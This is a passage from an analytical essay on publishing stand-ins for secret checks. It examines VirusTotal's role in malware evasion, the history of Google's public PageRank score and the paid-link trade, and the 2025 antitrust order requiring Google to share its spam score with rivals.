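Such warnings are rare for famous programs. *Crypto-Ransomware and Their Defenses* (2023) lists scans from 2022 in which no engine flagged the installers for Chrome, Discord or Dropbox. One engine out of nearly 70 flagged Firefox, and one flagged the file-compression program 7-Zip. Even very accurate engines will produce some false alarms when so many scan each file. If each of 70 engines wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, independently of the others, about 30% of harmless files would get at least one alarm.

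The engines are not independent. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose labels closely matched, and other engines that tended to follow another engine's changes. Five alarms may therefore come from one mistake. The software company Remote Utilities warns its customers that several engines may flag a harmless file, though it has an interest in their believing this. It quotes VirusTotal's position that developers should report false alarms to the company behind the engine.

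When a vendor accepts such a complaint, it corrects its engine, and the developer's program does not change. Cofone and Strandburg would call this error correction. A developer could also rewrite a harmless program until the alarm stops, which costs money without making anyone safer. Most VirusTotal engines are stricter than the desktop products, so some of this work will address warnings that customers would never have seen. The risk is greater for companies that protect their code, since Zhu and colleagues found that a vendor's VirusTotal and desktop versions disagreed on almost a quarter of the altered harmless files.

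Developers can't ignore these alarms, though, because customers can look up a program on VirusTotal. If customers treat a single detection as proof of malware, as many researchers have done, the public result damages sales even when the desktop product doesn't flag the program.

None of these studies counts how many honest developers use VirusTotal this way, but Van Liebergen and colleagues offer a hint. About 8.5% of the Android apps in their data lacked the digital signature that Android requires to install an app. They attribute this to developers uploading unfinished apps, perhaps to check for detections, or automatically as part of their release process. The figure doesn't separate honest developers from malware authors. It also leaves out many harmless apps, because for the first 11 months the researchers collected only reports with at least one detection.

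### Whether VirusTotal teaches evasion or exposes it

Whether VirusTotal does more harm than good depends partly on what malware authors would do without it. They could still buy antivirus products or pay for a private service, so VirusTotal adds evasion only among authors who would not have gone to that trouble, probably the less professional ones. Few of the suspected authors on VirusTotal visibly reduced detections of their files, and every upload left a copy for defenders.

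The demand for private services is further evidence that malware authors are harmed when VirusTotal shares their files, since they would otherwise have less reason to pay for private scanning. But this demand also weakens the case for VirusTotal as a source of warnings. If the most capable authors have moved to private services, the public records mostly show the careless ones, and defenders can no longer see the people they most need to watch.

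The benefit to defenders also depends on someone searching the uploads. If a public scanner only stored them, malware authors would still get feedback, but defenders would gain almost nothing. Huang and colleagues' system ran at a large security company for four months and found thousands of files that every engine had missed. On their own, the engines had caught few of these files after three weeks.

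A better test would compare malware that its developers had tested on VirusTotal with similar malware tested privately, measuring how long each went undetected after release and how many computers it reached. Graziano and colleagues report the delay for 228 files from a public service, but have no privately tested files to compare them with. Investigators might be able to supply that comparison if AVCheck's server recorded which files its customers tested.

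On the available evidence, VirusTotal probably does more to expose evasion than to help people learn it, but only because it logs submissions, shares files with vendors and lets researchers search for patterns. An operator who publishes a downloadable stand-in for a secret check gives up all three.

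## Search ranking: the published PageRank score and its withdrawal

From 2000 until April 2016, anyone could look up a web page's PageRank, a simple score published by Google. Because Google withdrew the score, we can in principle compare what happened while it was public with what happened afterward. No such comparison is possible for VirusTotal, which still publishes its results.

Google's private check has two stages, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in an antitrust case against the company. Google first crawls trillions of pages, scores them, and tries to keep spam and other worthless pages out of its index, the database it takes search results from. It then ranks the indexed pages for each search by combining many signals.

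### The internal value and the public score

PageRank is one of these signals. It estimates a page's importance from the links that point to it, and gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves important. In the usual textbook form, the value of page *p* is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* · Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*).

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, *N* is the total number of pages, and *d* is a constant, typically 0.85. Each page divides most of its own value equally among the pages it links to. Suppose two pages have ten links each, and their values are 100 and 2 (in arbitrary units). Each link on the first page passes on 8.5 and each link on the second passes on 0.17, so it takes 50 links from pages like the second to match one from the first.

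Google has probably changed the calculation since. The court quotes an internal document that describes PageRank as a measure of "distance from a known good source" and as one input to a page's quality score. Google's Gary Illyes confirmed in 2020 that the company still used the internal value, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2020).

The public saw a much cruder number. In 2000, Google released a toolbar for Internet Explorer with a meter that rated the page on screen from 0 to 10. Search Engine Land's March 2016 retrospective, *RIP Google PageRank score*, says that most toolbar users probably never turned the meter on. Those who did were specialists in search engine optimization (SEO), the business of raising a site's position in search results. Google benefited too, because the meter let it see which pages people were viewing.

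The public PageRank score predicted ranking poorly. It was rounded to a whole number, which hid differences between pages, and it changed only when Google released an update. It also reflected only one ranking signal, so a page with a low score could outrank a page with a high one. Google did not set the public score to be stricter than the real ranking, so its history is evidence about disclosure but not about whether a stricter public version would cause less gaming.

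### How the score put a price on links

Google's toolbar showed the PageRank score of everyone's pages, whereas a practice result on AILuminate covers only the developer's own chatbot. Because a link from an important page counts for more in the ranking, site owners could use the score to decide what to pay for a link on someone else's site. Search Engine Land describes how networks sprang up to sell such links.

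Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues measured part of this trade in *Dirty Jobs*. They collected 842,199 job advertisements posted on Freelancer.com between February 2004 and April 2011, and their software classified about 27,000 of them (3.2%) as requests for links. The more careful buyers specified the toolbar score of the pages that should carry the links and said they would check the work. The score made this practical because buyers could verify a stranger's work in seconds.

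The median offer per link rose with the page's score. It was nearly $5 for a link on a page with a score of 4, the score buyers requested most often, and over $25 for a score of 8. The sample was only about 320 requests, including just one for a score of 8, and the offers may differ from what buyers finally paid. The offers show that buyers valued links by the public score, but not whether the links raised anyone's rank or how many people would have bought links if Google had never published the score.

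Links meet all four conditions under which Cofone and Strandburg expect disclosure to seriously increase gaming. They are a rough proxy for quality, site owners can acquire more of them, a higher rank can repay the cost, and buying them does not improve the page.

The owner of a page with a high PageRank score could sell links from it even if the page ranked badly, so the score's inaccuracy did not stop the trade in links. Once people pay for a good public result, others have a reason to game it, whether or not it predicts the private result.

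Trusting the score could also hurt honest site owners. An owner whose page already ranked well despite a low score might spend money on links it didn't need, a harm similar to that of a false fail. Search Engine Land says that scores help some people focus their work, but that too many become obsessed with them and neglect other improvements.

### Penalties and repairs

Google first tried to stop the trade while keeping the score public. Its best-known target was SearchKing, a link network. Google lowered the PageRank scores of the network's site and some of its members, and removed other members from search results. SearchKing sued and lost because the judge ruled that search results are opinions protected by the First Amendment. Because the scores were public, link buyers could see the penalty, which presumably lowered what a site could charge for its links.

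According to Search Engine Land, new networks replaced the ones that Google caught. People also posted links in blog comments and forums, which cost almost nothing. In 2005, Google backed *nofollow*, a tag that websites can add to a link to stop it from passing on PageRank. This changed Google's private check without changing the public score. Link spam continued, perhaps because posting cost so little that a few untagged links made it worthwhile.

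### A withdrawal in stages

Google withdrew the score gradually. The dates below come from Search Engine Land and from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Fully Turns Off Feed To Toolbar PageRank* (2016).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Google asks site owners what they think of removing the score |
| 2009 | Google removes the score from its tools for site owners |
| 2010 | Google closes its web directory, which also displayed scores |
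| 2011 | Google stops supporting the toolbar in the Firefox browser |
| December 2013 | Google updates the scores for the last time |
| March 7, 2016 | Google begins removing the score from the toolbar |
| April 15, 2016 | Google shuts off the data feed, which other companies' tools had also used |

The trade site Search Engine Roundtable says Google had already stopped updating the score in 2012 and released the last update by accident. Search Engine Land, another trade site, says only that the update took ten months to arrive.

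In a statement quoted in Search Engine Watch's *Google is killing off PageRank from its Toolbar*, Google said that the score had become "less useful to users as a single isolated metric" and that retiring the display would avoid confusing people about its significance. It did not mention link selling when it explained the removal. Search Engine Land was harsher, saying in its headline that the score had "ruined the web" and blaming Google for making it visible at all.

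Both accounts may be right, since a score that confused honest site owners could also help people who sold links. But the retrospective partly undermines its own verdict by predicting that people will go on trading links "as long as people know that Google depends so much on them". Google's research papers and press releases had publicized its use of links before the toolbar existed, so some trade in links would probably have developed anyway. The toolbar score made it easier to set prices and check deliveries. The retrospective contains no figures that would separate the effect of the score from the effect of the earlier publicity.

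### Why the natural experiment is weak

A *natural experiment* is a change that researchers did not arrange but can study as if they had. Google's withdrawal of the PageRank score could serve as two such experiments, because the end of updates and the final shutdown removed different information. After updates ended in December 2013, site owners could no longer see new links raise their scores. Link buyers could still look up a page's old score until the shutdown in April 2016.

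Some people apparently still used the old scores. Schwartz (2016), in *Google Toolbar PageRank officially goes dark*, reports that dozens of people asked over the following weekend where their PageRank had gone, more than two years after the last update.

To measure the effect of either change, a researcher could compare advertisements for links with advertisements for a related service that didn't depend on the score, such as writing articles for websites:

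effect of withdrawal = change in link advertisements − change in article advertisements

If link advertisements fell by 30% in the year after the shutdown and article advertisements fell by 20%, the estimated effect would be a fall of 10 percentage points. Motoyama and colleagues supply the kind of data this calculation needs, but their data end in April 2011, before either change, so they provide only a baseline.

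Even with complete data, a fall in link sales could have causes other than the score's withdrawal. According to Search Engine Watch, machine learning was becoming more important to ranking by 2016, and links possibly less so. If links did less for a site's rank, people would have bought fewer of them whether or not Google published a score. The toolbar had also lost much of its audience, partly because Google never released it for its own browser, Chrome.

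A steady level of link sales would be just as hard to interpret. Search Engine Land expected some people to turn to other companies' estimates of how authoritative a page is. Outsiders can build such a score without Google's help because they can find many of the links to a page by crawling the web. If sellers switched to these substitutes, as some malware authors did when they moved from VirusTotal to private scanners, the trade could continue with little interruption even if Google's score had been harmful.

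Substitute scores also leave honest site owners with a worse guide. Search Engine Land calls them guesses, and Google does not control how accurate they are or how their makers describe them.

The withdrawal also couldn't undo the effects of publishing the score. By 2016, sellers had customers and buyers knew how to find them. According to the retrospective, the score launched the link economy, but that economy had long since stopped depending on it. If so, comparing the years just before and after the shutdown would underestimate the harm from publication. A better comparison would begin before 2000, when there was no public score, but the Freelancer.com data start four years too late for that.

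### Publishing rules and aims

Google also publishes guidance for site owners and the instructions for the human raters who judge its search results. Because these documents describe what Google wants without evaluating any particular page, they resemble the published designs that Truong and colleagues recommend for AI benchmarks, and nobody can use them to set the price of a link.

People can still follow the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose. Motoyama and colleagues classify some link buyers' advertisements as "white hat", the SEO industry's term for work that respects search engines' guidelines. These buyers asked for links that would avoid the search engines' countermeasures, for example by ruling out links from blacklisted sites. An honest site owner and a careful link buyer could thus consult the same list of forbidden practices for opposite reasons. The study doesn't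 show whether buyers learned these rules from official guidance, other buyers or trial and error.

People can also game broad aims. Search engines try to detect copied text and give it less weight, which created demand for text that looked original. Motoyama and colleagues found 72,912 advertisements for articles and similar content, more than two and a half times as many as for links. Buyers often wanted existing material rewritten to pass CopyScape, a commercial plagiarism detector. They were using CopyScape as an unofficial public version of the search engines' secret check.

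To judge the quality of this work, the researchers ordered 60 articles on skin care from ten freelancers. All but two passed CopyScape, and they found the articles understandable and on topic. Whether such an article counts as gaming depends on what it gives readers. Even if its author only wanted a higher rank, it would improve the web if it added a clear explanation that was missing, but not if it only reworded an existing page.

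It is harder to show that honest sites gain from the guidance, partly because sites compete for rank, whereas any number of chatbots can pass a safety test. If every site owner followed good advice equally well, their average rank would not change, although searchers would find better pages. A fair test would therefore measure both whether searchers found what they needed and whether individual sites rose.

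The antitrust case provides some indirect evidence. The US District Court for the District of Columbia describes RankEmbed, a ranking model that Google trained on search records and human raters' scores. If the raters follow the published instructions and the model learns what they reward, pages that meet the instructions should tend to rank higher, which gives honest site owners a reason to read the instructions. But this is an inference from how Google trains the model, and the court did not examine whether sites that followed the instructions gained visitors.

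### Sharing a spam score with competitors

The same case led to an order to disclose some of Google's secret signals, though only to competitors. The court had found in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through exclusive contracts that gave it far more data on users' searches than its rivals had. The US government and a group of states then asked the court to make Google share information about the pages in its index. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on September 2, 2025:

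| Information requested | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quality measures, of which PageRank is a key part | Google may withhold them | They come largely from sources other than user data |
| Popularity | Google may withhold it | The plaintiffs did not show how far it depends on user data |
| Any signals that an oversight committee might add later | Google may withhold them | Google is entitled to know exactly what it must share |
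| Spam score | Google must share it | It would help rivals avoid crawling worthless pages |

Google must also share basic facts about each page, such as its address and when Google last crawled it. Each approved competitor gets one snapshot of the data, with no updates. The court noted that Google had shared comparable data with Yahoo Japan under a 2010 agreement.

The reasons in the table concern competition, not whether disclosure would help people game the ranking. Google argued that competitors could reverse engineer its quality and popularity signals, but Judge Mehta had already decided that Google need not share them and left the argument unresolved. He also conceded that the evidence did not establish how much the spam score depends on user data, although a similar gap had counted against sharing the popularity signal. In explaining why Google must share the spam score, he discussed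 its value to rivals but not its possible value to spammers. The decision is therefore weak support for claims that disclosing spam signals is safe or that disclosing quality signals is dangerous.

The court added safeguards when it entered its final judgment on December 5, 2025. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the case explains that competitors will receive the data under a license that bars them from selling it or passing it on without permission from the court or its technical committee. They must also meet data security standards and renew their approval every year. Mehta preferred annual renewal to audits prompted by suspicion because the damage would probably be done before anyone had a reason to start an audit. Leaked data can't be made secret again, though a license can deter competitors from passing it on.

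Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit in which Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of Search, argued against sharing the spam score. "Fighting spam depends on obscurity," Reid wrote. If the scores leaked, spammers could see which legitimate sites Google trusted and buy or hack those.

That danger is plausible, and sharing the data only once would not remove it. The snapshot would gradually go out of date, but people might still use it, as some did with toolbar PageRank scores more than two years after the last update.

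Reid makes the more general claim that outside knowledge of a spam-fighting signal "eliminates the value" of it, which is harder to accept. PageRank is mainly a measure of quality, but people have tried to manipulate it for decades. Its method is widely known, and Google kept using it during the 16 years when a rough version of its scores was public, so publicity evidently did not make it worthless. Publicity may still have made it less reliable, and Google spent years fighting the trade in links. Reid also had a reason to stress the danger, because the affidavit supported Google's attempt to delay the order.

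The court has not yet had to decide whether Reid is right. On May 7, 2026, Mehta refused to suspend the data sharing while Google appeals, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). The sharing was still months away, and the judge wrote that nobody yet had "any concrete point of reference for the harms" it might cause. The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension.

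The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on October 21, defends the data-sharing order. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.
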